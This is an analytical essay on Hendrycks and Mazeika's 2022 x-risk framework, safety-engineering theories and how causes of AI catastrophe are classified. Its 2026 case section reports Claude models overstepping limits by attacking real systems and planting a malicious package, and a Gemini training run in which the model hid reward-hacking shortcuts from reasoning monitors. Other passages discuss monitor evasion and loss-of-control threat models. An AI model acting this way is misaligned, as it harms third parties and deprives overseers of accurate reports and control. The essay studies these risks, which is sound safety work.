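# Diffuse risk factors and direct causes of AI catastrophe

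## What Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in 2022

A diffuse risk factor is a condition that makes many kinds of accident more likely, though investigators can seldom trace any one accident to it. If a chemical company keeps cutting its maintenance budget, it will probably have more leaks and fires, but investigators of any given leak will find a corroded valve. The valve is a direct cause because a short, identifiable chain of events links it to the harm. Researchers who study industrial accidents have argued for decades about how much weight to give each kind of cause.

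Some researchers think that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Much of the research meant to prevent this aims at particular technical failures, such as an AI system that deceives its operators. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that this focus is too narrow. In their view, the risk also depends on how AI developers think about safety, how much competitive pressure they face, and many similar conditions, and research that improves those conditions can also count as work on existential risk.

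Dan Hendrycks was then at UC Berkeley and Mantas Mazeika at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They wrote for other machine-learning researchers who run experiments and want their work to reduce existential risk. They noted that some estimates put the probability of catastrophe over the next century in single-digit percentages, and did not say that it was likely. They argued that AI safety researchers had no proper method for analysing the risk, and they borrowed one from safety engineering.

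### The vocabulary

A hazard, in the paper's terms, is a source of danger with the potential to harm, and a failure mode is a particular way in which a system might fail. Hazards enter a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The owners of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika multiply these three factors in their risk formula, but the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. They then divide the whole by "ability to cope" and conclude that the risk is unlimited, since nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. Because the formula is not arithmetic, it gives weak support for that conclusion. The simpler point, that there is no second try, does not need the division.

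They also measure reliability in "nines". An event that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. On the simplifying assumption that existential catastrophe occurs at random at a constant rate, each extra nine cuts that rate tenfold, and civilisation lasts ten times as long on average. Improving a diffuse factor will hardly ever remove a risk outright, but on this model a partial improvement is still very valuable.

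Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the difference between direct causes and diffuse factors mostly by example, and do not formally define either term. Their direct causes are hazards, vulnerabilities and failure modes, such as weaponised AI, AI that seeks power, hidden functions that a developer has not noticed, and proxy misspecification, where a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, a recommender system might maximise watch time at the expense of its users' wellbeing. Their diffuse factors, which they also call contributing or systemic factors, include safety culture (the attitudes and beliefs about safety held by the people who build a system), incentives, staffing, audits and regulation.

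### The argument

AI safety researchers are often asked to explain in a few steps how their work would prevent a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika objected to this demand.

1. Older methods of accident analysis look for a "root cause" that sets off a sequence of events ending in the failure. Such methods capture only linear causation.
2. Modern systems have feedback loops, several causes acting at once, processes that reinforce themselves and small events with large consequences.
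3. Safety is therefore a property of the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the machines together with the people, organisations and rules around them.
4. So research can reduce risk by improving some part of that wider system, even if it fixes no specific failure mode.

The first three steps come from safety engineering and the sociology of accidents, mainly from Nancy Leveson, Charles Perrow and studies of high reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. The fourth step applies them to AI research.

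The idea of nonlinear causation has familiar examples. Many smokers never get cancer, and a doctor often can't prove that smoking caused a particular patient's cancer, yet quitting is plainly a good way to avoid the disease. Likewise, it is hard to blame a given hurricane on climate change, but slowing climate change should still make extreme weather rarer. These cases show that a cause can matter across a population even if no single case can be traced to it. But the evidence in these cases comes from statistics on many patients and many storms, and nobody will have such statistics for existential catastrophes.

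If the premises hold, it follows only that indirect work can reduce risk, not that a given piece of indirect work does so or that diffuse factors matter more than direct causes. To argue that one such factor, safety culture, is important, Hendrycks and Mazeika rely on Leveson, whom they quote as calling it "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Their own priorities are more conventional. They rate the importance of twelve research problems on a rough three-point scale. Machine learning for cyberdefence and machine learning to improve political leaders' judgement, for which the case is largely indirect, both fall short of the top mark, but cooperative AI, which they also class as work on the wider system, receives it.

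Even people who favour indirect work acknowledge that the longer the path from a project to its goal, the easier it is to lose sight of the goal. Researchers who never cared much about existential risk may take over an agenda and start optimising for whatever the field rewards, and some who did care may drift the same way. Indirect work therefore still needs a causal explanation of how it helps, even if that explanation is long. Someone, such as a funder or a senior researcher, has to keep checking that the work still bears on the original problem.

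Hendrycks and Mazeika also use the argument against a rival approach, in which theorists try to design a mechanism that would make advanced AI completely safe. One of their objections is that this work does nothing to improve the safety culture of the experimental researchers who will build the systems. They concede that a paradigm change in machine learning would make earlier experimental safety work less useful, but they think the work's effects on safety culture and other systemic factors would last.

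### The factors and the three scopes

Some of the factors on their list concern people's attitudes. Besides safety culture, these include "leadership epistemics", meaning the awareness and prudence of an organisation's leaders and the quality of its collective thinking. Others concern money, such as whether a company has a safety team and whether that team has enough staff, computing power and data. Another is the cost of each safety feature, because designers are more likely to include cheap ones.

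Another group covers monitoring and maintenance. Operators who get too many alarms stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue, which better monitoring tools can reduce. Less inspection and preventive maintenance makes failures more likely. Hendrycks and Mazeika also include general design principles in this group, such as redundancy and defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

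Incentives are another factor, including whether a field rewards safety improvements that don't add to a model's general abilities. Pressure to deliver quickly or keep up with competitors can lead teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs. Social pressure and regulation encourage safety, though Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that these often address failures only after the fact.

Machine-learning research can affect some of these risk factors indirectly, though it can't give a company a safety team. The paper's running example is anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of unusual inputs or behaviour. Better detectors could reduce alarm fatigue and make inspection cheaper, and a good public dataset can draw other researchers into the problem and so change what the field regards as normal. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that timing matters, citing a report for the US Department of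 Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. These effects are plausible, but research can change costs, tools and research norms much more easily than it can change competition or law.

The paper also sorts risks by where they arise:

| Scope | What is at issue | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Whether an individual system can operate safely | Anomalies, adversaries, unexpected new abilities |
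| Operational | Whether an organisation can run the system safely | Alarm fatigue, model theft, competitive pressure, weak safety culture |
| Institutional and societal | Whether society and its main institutions act prudently | An AI arms race, incentives to build AI weapons |

This division differs from the one between direct causes and diffuse factors. Model theft, for instance, is an operational risk, but a stolen model may lead to harm quite directly. Competition appears both between organisations and, as an arms race, across society.

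### The x-risk sheet

To put this into practice, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to fill in and attach to their papers. It has fifteen questions, seven with written answers and eight with tick-boxes. One question covers direct effects and another covers diffuse effects. The second part of the sheet is based on Hendrycks and Mazeika's separate proposal that safety researchers should show that their methods improve safety more than they improve general capabilities.

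Hendrycks and Mazeika's first worked example is adversarial training, a technique for making a neural network harder to fool. During training, an adversary makes small changes to the inputs, choosing the ones that do the most damage, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. They list its direct effects as reducing vulnerability and addressing several forms of proxy misspecification. They reason that a powerful AI pursuing a flawed objective will behave like an attacker, looking for every weakness in that objective, so an objective trained to withstand attack should be safer to pursue. They admit that the mathematical measure of "small changes" in the original work may not carry over to that setting.

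Under diffuse effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika list defence in depth, the cost of safety features, monitoring tools that withstand attack, and safety culture. They include safety culture because the work gave the field a metric to compete on.

They also tick the box for competitive pressure, which means that adversarial training trades off strongly against capability or economic value. It makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs and considerably more expensive to train, which is why, they write, most real-world image classifiers did not use it. Under their guidance, a tick here is evidence that a method is not viable without firm regulation. A few lines later, they count the same loss of accuracy in the method's favour because it shows that the method does not advance capabilities. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that a technique can score well on the sheet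 for the same property that keeps companies from adopting it. The mention of "safety feature costs" is also hard to reconcile with a method that raises them, unless they hope that later research will bring the costs down.

The answers about diffuse risk factors have little support in the other examples either. Four of the five completed sheets in the paper include a claim that the work benefits safety culture, but none of the four includes evidence that anyone's attitude changed.

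### Criticism of the sheet, and its use after 2022

Little published criticism addresses the paper by name, but the sheet did attract some. In *Safetywashing*, a July 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) proposed that word for misleadingly presenting a project as helpful to AI safety. Hendrycks replied in the comments that the sheets were meant to deal with this, and that his group now put them in its papers. A commenter called Bird Concept was unconvinced, and was reminded of the ethics-style questionnaires that psychology students rush through before a deadline. The commenter argued that, at such a high level of abstraction, most AI papers reduce existential risk in some corner case, and that routine use of the sheet would push researchers to claim one.

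A colleague of Hendrycks, writing as TW123, answered that researchers already make vague claims about safety in conversation and to funders, and that critics can at least attack a written claim. TW123 wanted the sheet only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or that seek safety funding, and would have worried if every conference required it.

The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, held at one of the main machine-learning conferences, offered $50,000 in awards for papers that adequately explained their relation to existential risk, though their announcement did not mention the sheet.

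Researchers continued to use the sheet until at least March 2024. Completed sheets appear in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from human teachers with different levels of expertise; *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), on governance; *SuperHF* (2023), on a simpler way to train models from human feedback; *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering a model's internal states; and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), on removing dangerous knowledge from models. Hendrycks co-authored the last two, so researchers outside his group also used the sheet, but a handful of papers is very few for a field the size of machine learning.

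Their answers give some support to both sides of the LessWrong exchange. In *The Expertise Problem*, the researchers wrote that better learning from human feedback had already made AI systems more capable and might hasten the risks they hoped to reduce. They expected the net effect to be good but said they were unsure, and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the counterargument. TW123 had hoped for this kind of admission. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* says the work hastens AI only as any comprehensive model of society might, an answer that would fit almost any paper on governance.

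The entry for diffuse effects in *The WMDP Benchmark* is odder because it describes a long, uncertain chain of events, much like the stories Hendrycks and Mazeika had said researchers should not be required to tell. Cyberattacks could cause economic and political instability, which could lead to conflict between great powers and so raise the chance of existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika had used nearly the same sequence in 2022 to argue for research on cyberdefence.

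## The safety theories behind the argument, and where they conflict

Hendrycks and Mazeika took their view of safety from three groups of researchers, whom they cite side by side. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents for long periods. The engineer Nancy Leveson has her own theory. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she, Dulac and colleagues argued that Perrow and the Berkeley group had both mistaken what causes accidents. All of these researchers look beyond the individual machine to the organisation that runs it, but they disagree about what that organisation should do.

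### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small local problem became a crisis because the operators misunderstood what was happening. The plant came close to a disastrous release of radiation.

Perrow attributed what he called system accidents, or normal accidents, to two properties of a system. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads fast to many others. If a system has both properties, small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because people should expect them from such systems, even if they are rare.

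Perrow doubted that extra safeguards would help. Redundancy (duplicating a part or a job so that one can fail without harm) also adds parts that can interact, and it tempts people to take more risks. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off in 1966 and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. In 1986, managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, trusting a backup seal to hold if the main one failed, but the main seal's failure made the backup fail too.

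Perrow concluded that society should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be extremely serious. He also saw a dilemma for anyone who has to run one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), an earlier attempt to apply this literature to AI, describes the dilemma as a trade-off. Central control makes an organisation simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while local control loosens the coupling but makes the organisation more complex.

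### High reliability organisations

The Berkeley group thought that some organisations had escaped this dilemma. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that their research began in the mid-1980s. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, Psych Safety's summary of the 1991 article that set the field's agenda, lists their field sites as US air traffic control, the navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

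These organisations set their goals centrally, through training and a strong shared culture, but left many decisions to the people on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. They also used a lot of redundancy. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a plane as it lands, and an officer oversees them. Karl Weick and others later described the attitudes behind such practices, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations. The researchers concluded that other organisations could avoid system accidents by adopting similar attitudes and behaviour.

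It is less clear which organisations count as highly reliable. Karlene Roberts, one of the group, proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any dangerous business would pass this test, because one can imagine a possible disaster every second of the day. They would rather compare accident rates, and carrier landings have a higher rate than many other high-risk activities.

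### STAMP and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson calls her theory STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. She treats safety as a control problem and argues that accidents happen when no person or component enforces the conditions that keep the system safe. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999.

The lander used engines to slow its descent, and a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs was supposed to detect the ground so that the software could switch the engines off. When the legs unfolded on the way down, they set off brief false signals, which engineers knew would happen even with working legs. But the software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines. The Los Angeles Times, in *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, put the likely height of the shutoff at about 130 feet and the speed of impact at about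 50 miles per hour.

Leveson and colleagues hold that the legs, the engines and the software all did what their specifications required. The designers had not considered how the unfolding legs would affect the engine software. Leveson therefore treats reliability and safety as separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. A component is reliable if it has a high probability of doing what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses.

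The claim that every part worked is debatable in this example. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) blamed missing code and inadequate software testing, and most people would call software with missing code a defective component. The two accounts are compatible if the specification didn't require that code, but then the claim depends on not counting a bad specification as a bad part. The cause is also inferred. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, investigators found compelling evidence that the engines had shut down early but had no flight data to confirm it.

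Four ideas do most of the work in STAMP, and the lander illustrates them all:

- **Safety constraints** are the conditions that must hold if the system is to stay safe. For the lander, one such constraint is that the engines must keep running until it reaches the ground.
- A **process model** is a controller's picture of the thing it controls. The lander's software had the wrong picture, because it registered a landing while the craft was still in the air. People can make the same mistake: a health minister who receives no reports of bad water may believe that a town's supply is safe.
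- **Feedback** keeps the process model accurate. The leg sensors supplied the lander's feedback, and it was misleading.
- The **control hierarchy** runs from the machine up through engineers and managers to regulators and legislators. Each level sets limits for the level below and needs reports back on whether they are working.

Because of the hierarchy, an analyst using STAMP looks beyond the software. The Los Angeles Times reported an outside panel's estimate that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%, so the analyst would also examine how NASA judged the risk of flying on that budget. Sensible decisions at these higher levels can also combine to cause an accident. Before the ferry accident at Zeebrugge, different people decided on ship design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and timetables without knowing how their choices would interact.

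### The critique of 2009

Perrow charted industries by complexity and coupling, but Leveson and colleagues point out that accident rates do not follow his chart. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners seldom crash. He rated manufacturing low on both measures, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Mining is also fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous.

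Critics think Perrow ignored how much harm each system could do and assumed that all the systems in an industry share one design. Engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some of his ratings from accident rates, which would make the argument circular.

The mismatch with accident rates is weaker evidence against Perrow's theory than it seems. The theory concerns accidents in which failures interact unexpectedly, and rockfalls can kill many people in a mine without this kind of accident. The circularity is a more serious problem, because nobody can test the theory without measuring complexity and coupling independently of the accidents.

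The Berkeley researchers have a different problem, which is that they studied only successes. Organisations with poor records may have had the same practices, so the fieldwork cannot show that the practices kept anyone safe. Leveson and colleagues suggest other explanations for the good records:

- **Loose coupling.** Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps planes well apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake.
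- **Stable, familiar technology.** La Porte and his co-author wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work. Carrier aviation had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. The space shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, against a total of just over 4,000 critical components, according to Dulac and colleagues.
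- **Few conflicting goals.** The researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather at little cost. In war, or in a company with deadlines and customers, caution is more expensive.

These explanations fit air traffic control and the aircraft carriers well, but Diablo Canyon less easily, because it is a nuclear plant, the kind of system Perrow began with, and the critique does not discuss it.

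Leveson's theory, STAMP, has not passed the test that she and her co-authors set for the others. They list projects that used it, from the shuttle programme to outpatient surgery, as proof that it is practical. The list shows that people can use the method, but not that organisations using it have fewer accidents.

The theories do agree that safety erodes. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile Perrow with the Berkeley group by taking time into account. An organisation may be highly reliable for years while its staff slowly drift away from written procedures. When an emergency then forces its parts to work closely together again, nobody is ready. Leveson likewise expects controls to weaken over time unless someone checks them.

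### What the conflict means for the 2022 paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika do not mention any of these disagreements, although they cite the 2009 critique to support their point about indirect causes. They also write that the concepts they borrow have let dozens of industries run dangerous systems "without catastrophes", and cite Leveson and Perrow for this. Perrow is a strange authority for that claim, because he argued that some catastrophes are unavoidable. Anyone who accepted his conclusion and thought that advanced AI was complex and tightly coupled would argue against building it.

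The conflict also affects their recommendations, such as to keep adding nines of reliability. Leveson and colleagues note that engineers calculated a mean time between failures of 10,000 years for nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design. That is a failure chance of about one in 10,000 each year, or four nines, for the design involved in the worst nuclear accident in history.

More nines of reliability do mean more safety if success means that no catastrophe occurs, which is how Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term when they discuss existential risk. But researchers cannot count the catastrophes that a new AI system will avoid. They can count how often it passes a test, and that pass rate may rise while the organisation around the system becomes more dangerous.

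Hendrycks and Mazeika list redundancy first among their design principles, whereas Leveson and colleagues rank it among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They accept that redundancy protects against random, independent failures, but it does little against a design mistake, because the backup often shares the mistake. This is a real concern for AI, since two monitoring models trained on similar data would probably miss many of the same things. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend loose coupling and fail-safes, so they cover some of what Leveson prefers, but they give no order of priority.

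The guidance for the x-risk sheet also lists practices from high reliability organisations, including rotating jobs, studying near-misses, and leaving decisions to operational staff with the right expertise. AI companies differ from those organisations on nearly every point in the 2009 critique. They replace their main product every few months, cannot fully explain how it works, and compete with determined rivals to sell it.

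Some of the practices might still transfer. Leveson and colleagues explain that a junior sailor can safely have the power to call off a landing because doing so almost always leaves the plane safe. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who pulls up may fly into the path of another plane. By the same reasoning, an AI company could probably let any engineer halt a release, but should not let any engineer waive a safety check.

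There is also a tension over relying on people. One question on the sheet counts against any method that depends strongly on human reliability, and the accompanying notes cite a maxim that such systems are always unreliable. Yet safety culture, the factor that Hendrycks and Mazeika emphasise most, works entirely through people. The two can be consistent if a good culture helps people catch each other's errors, like the crew who share control of the arresting gear, but the tick-box can't record whether a method works this way.

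Hendrycks and Mazeika could fairly answer that they wrote a practical checklist, not a theory of accidents. A reminder to study near-misses is useful to a researcher whoever first suggested it, and the same is true of most of the list. But where the theories give opposite advice, such as on whether to add a backup or how much discretion to give staff, a researcher needs to know which advice to follow. These conflicts also weaken the paper's appeal to authority. If the experts disagree about what has kept dangerous industries safe, their combined reputation cannot support every item on the list.

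### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are confident that the lessons do carry over. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They think AI is much less novel than its developers believe, and that AI companies are repeating the mistakes behind earlier disasters, such as constant rushing, suppressing bad news and blaming operators. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018. The automated system failed to recognise the cyclist, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. People who only supervise a machine tend to lose concentration, so the driver was a weak safeguard from the start.

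Kroll and colleagues criticize a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others, among other papers, for treating AI as something entirely new. The 2022 paper is much closer to their position, since it draws on the same safety engineering. But Kroll and colleagues reject the whole question of existential risk from AI because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. Their examples support using safety engineering on today's AI products, but don't show whether it would work on the much more capable systems that worry Hendrycks and Mazeika.

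One reason for doubt is that industries learned many of these lessons from accidents. Kroll and colleagues themselves quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Nobody can learn that way from an existential catastrophe, though smaller AI accidents may give some warning.

Another objection is that engineers developed systems theory for systems no more intelligent than the people controlling them. A reactor may surprise its operators, but it does not try to mislead them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, answer that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands, which is more capable than any one person. The comparison helps only a little, because the members of an organisation have roughly human abilities, differ in their aims and can report on one another, none of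 which need be true of an advanced AI system. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ from people in speed and in how far it can scale up deception, and they call it an open question whether their framework applies to AI at or above human level.

A more recent study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), better shows what the methods can do now. It uses public documents to model a typical AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. The study applies STPA, a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who controls what, and asks how each control action could become unsafe, for instance by coming too late. The study also uses two related methods, one to find gaps in published plans and one to find ways ordinary work can drift into danger.

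One hazard they found is that the safety team may order an agent to stop only after it has done harm. The warning may wait in a queue, or the company's approval procedure may be too slow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described reviewing agents' work after a session ends, so a warning could arrive after the company has accepted the code.

The published safety plans also named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who could cut it back, roughly the reverse of the arrangement on an aircraft carrier. Carlucci and colleagues described how safeguards could weaken together over months through changes that might each be reasonable: staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same amount of time.

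These are possible hazards, and Carlucci and colleagues had no company data to check whether any of them occurs. They also used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, and they accept that other analysts would have produced a different set. Still, an AI company could check most of the findings against its own records, and testing only the model would not have revealed them. STPA worked on an AI company with almost no changes, which is good evidence that the organisational lessons transfer.

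The evidence does not cover AI systems that work against their controllers. The method for studying drift assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that deliberately evaded monitoring would break that assumption. STPA can include such an agent as a hazard, but listing it does not provide a way to control it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that STPA, which is Leveson's method, might still be useful because it could show designers that a planned system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it, which would match Perrow's conclusion.

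## Whether direct causes and diffuse factors can be told apart

Hendrycks and Mazeika give no rule for deciding whether a cause is direct or diffuse, and some things fall into both groups under their definitions. They count hazards as direct causes, but they define a "systemic hazard" as one that comes from social factors such as safety culture and management. Safety culture is their main example of a diffuse factor. Anyone who wants to use the distinction, for instance to decide which research to fund, needs a clearer test.

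### Three possible tests

One way to tell direct causes from diffuse factors is to count the steps between each cause and the harm. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) sorts the causes of the Zeebrugge ferry accident in roughly this way. The two events nearest to the harm are that an assistant boatswain did not close the ship's doors and that the first officer, who was supposed to check, had already left the car deck. The conditions that led to those events, such as the first officer's wish to stay on schedule, are a step further back. The owner's need for ships that could load and unload quickly enough to compete is furthest away.

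But the number of steps depends on the investigator, who can describe the officer's early departure as one event or as ten, and can start the story at any point. Leveson gives the example of an oil platform whose foundation fails. An analyst may treat that failure as the start of the accident, but the builders may have used poor materials, perhaps because of a tight budget or weak government oversight.

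Another test is whether a cause contributes to one failure mode or to many. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply a similar test to research priorities, rating a problem as more important if it strongly influences many existential failure modes. But some technical problems also have very broad effects. Deception by an AI system, for example, is on their list of failure modes, yet it would weaken almost any safeguard that relies on testing or questioning the system.

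The third test is whether removing the cause would have prevented the loss or only changed what triggered it. Leveson applies it to the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a leak of toxic gas killed at least 2,000 people. Someone had washed out a pipe without first inserting a disk to seal it off. Leveson argues that even with the disk in place, "something else would have triggered an accident". The company had halved the maintenance and operating staff, and several safety devices were out of operation at the same time. She draws on Rasmussen, who argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that when a safety measure blocks one trigger, another will very likely set off the accident later.

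This is the most useful of the three tests because it identifies what would have to change to prevent the harm. But it relies on a claim about events that never happened. Leveson's evidence includes a similar leak at Bhopal a year earlier, which suggests that leaks would have continued, but the earlier leak was not a catastrophe. She also writes that many, if not most, of the victims would have lived if the company had told people nearby to close their eyes and cover their faces with a wet cloth. If so, one prompt warning could have prevented most of the deaths, even at a badly run plant.

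The answer also depends on the period we consider. The disk would have prevented the leak that night, but perhaps not another leak within five years.

### Two cases from 2026

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

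In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

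The misconfiguration and the recklessness were both close to the harm, so counting the steps between cause and harm does not separate them. Counting the kinds of failure each could cause does. The misconfiguration led to one kind, in which a model reached real systems during a test. Recklessness could lead to many kinds, and Anthropic had already seen an earlier model search for users' credentials without permission. By this measure, the model's recklessness looks like a diffuse factor and the organisation's misconfiguration looks like a direct cause. It is therefore wrong to assume that technical causes are direct and organisational ones diffuse.

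Under the third test, both causes were necessary. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, as intended. Models that stayed within the limits of their task would have done no harm, even with the connection open.

It is harder to say whether fixing the misconfiguration would only have delayed a similar incident. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, so such openings seem to be rare. But in a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Another opening would therefore probably have led to more harm, though Anthropic warns that models may behave differently in the real world.

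Some causes came earlier. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. These gaps fit the usual idea of a diffuse factor, but they do not explain why the models reasoned as they did. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one.

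The other case did no known harm. AI models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that during a training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for these shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working out an answer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong.

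Google also had a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This comparison is close to the third test and is good evidence that the mistake directly caused the loss of disclosure.

The answer changes if the harm is a future catastrophe. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch many kinds of bad behaviour, so many failures are harder to notice when a model discloses less of it. The mistaken penalty would then be several steps from the harm and would contribute to many failure modes, much as a broken smoke alarm makes many fires worse without starting any. The same mistake is a direct cause of one harm and a diffuse factor in another, so classifying a cause requires first specifying the harm.

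### Competition as a proximate cause

Hendrycks and Mazeika changed how they classified competition within a year. In 2022, they listed competitive pressure as a diffuse factor. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs (systems that escape human control), and its conclusion calls these sources "four proximate causes". A proximate cause is normally close to the harm, but competition was the most distant cause in Leveson's account of the ferry.

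This may be partly loose wording. The 2023 paper also calls AI races an "environmental/structural" cause. In one of its scenarios, a company in a race spends less on information security, one of its AI systems is leaked, and someone with bad intentions uses it. Competition here is a diffuse factor that acts through two of the other three categories.

In other scenarios, competition causes the harm much more directly. Armed forces might hand decisions to automated weapons because their rivals are doing so, and an accident could then turn into a war before anyone can step in. Companies might give AI systems more and more control to keep up. Nobody in these scenarios has to intend harm or make an obvious mistake, so competition explains most of what goes wrong.

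The choice of category can affect what a funder overlooks. A funder who treats races as one of four risks may miss how they worsen the other three. But if the funder treats competition only as background, they may never consider a scenario in which it is the main problem.

### Structure as a way of looking at risk

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that builds on work by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, defines structural factors as incentives that make people more likely to cause harm, even if they are competent and mean well. It recommends treating structure mainly as a perspective on any risk rather than as a separate class of risks.

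The post compares this to preventing avalanches. A park could try to stop careless hikers from setting one off, but there are many of them and it would have to stop them all. Changing how steep the trails are might work better. Another example is the fatal crash of Uber's test car in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem too cautious next to competitors' vehicles, so the crash was partly an accident and partly a result of incentives.

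On this view, the better question is how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. It makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. Comparing measures this way fits the two cases from 2026 better than a fixed list does, because the same incident can have both technical and organisational remedies.

The perspective does not establish how much any remedy would help. In a later comment, one of the post's writers doubted even its looser categories. The writer said that harm often comes from a mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives, and that it is unclear what it means for a risk to come "mostly" from one of them.

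### When gradual damage is the catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that slow, scattered damage could itself lead to an existential catastrophe. It contrasts this "accumulative" hypothesis with a "decisive" one, in which an extremely capable AI system causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

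To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2035. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed trust, governments watch their citizens closely, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has upset the economy. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

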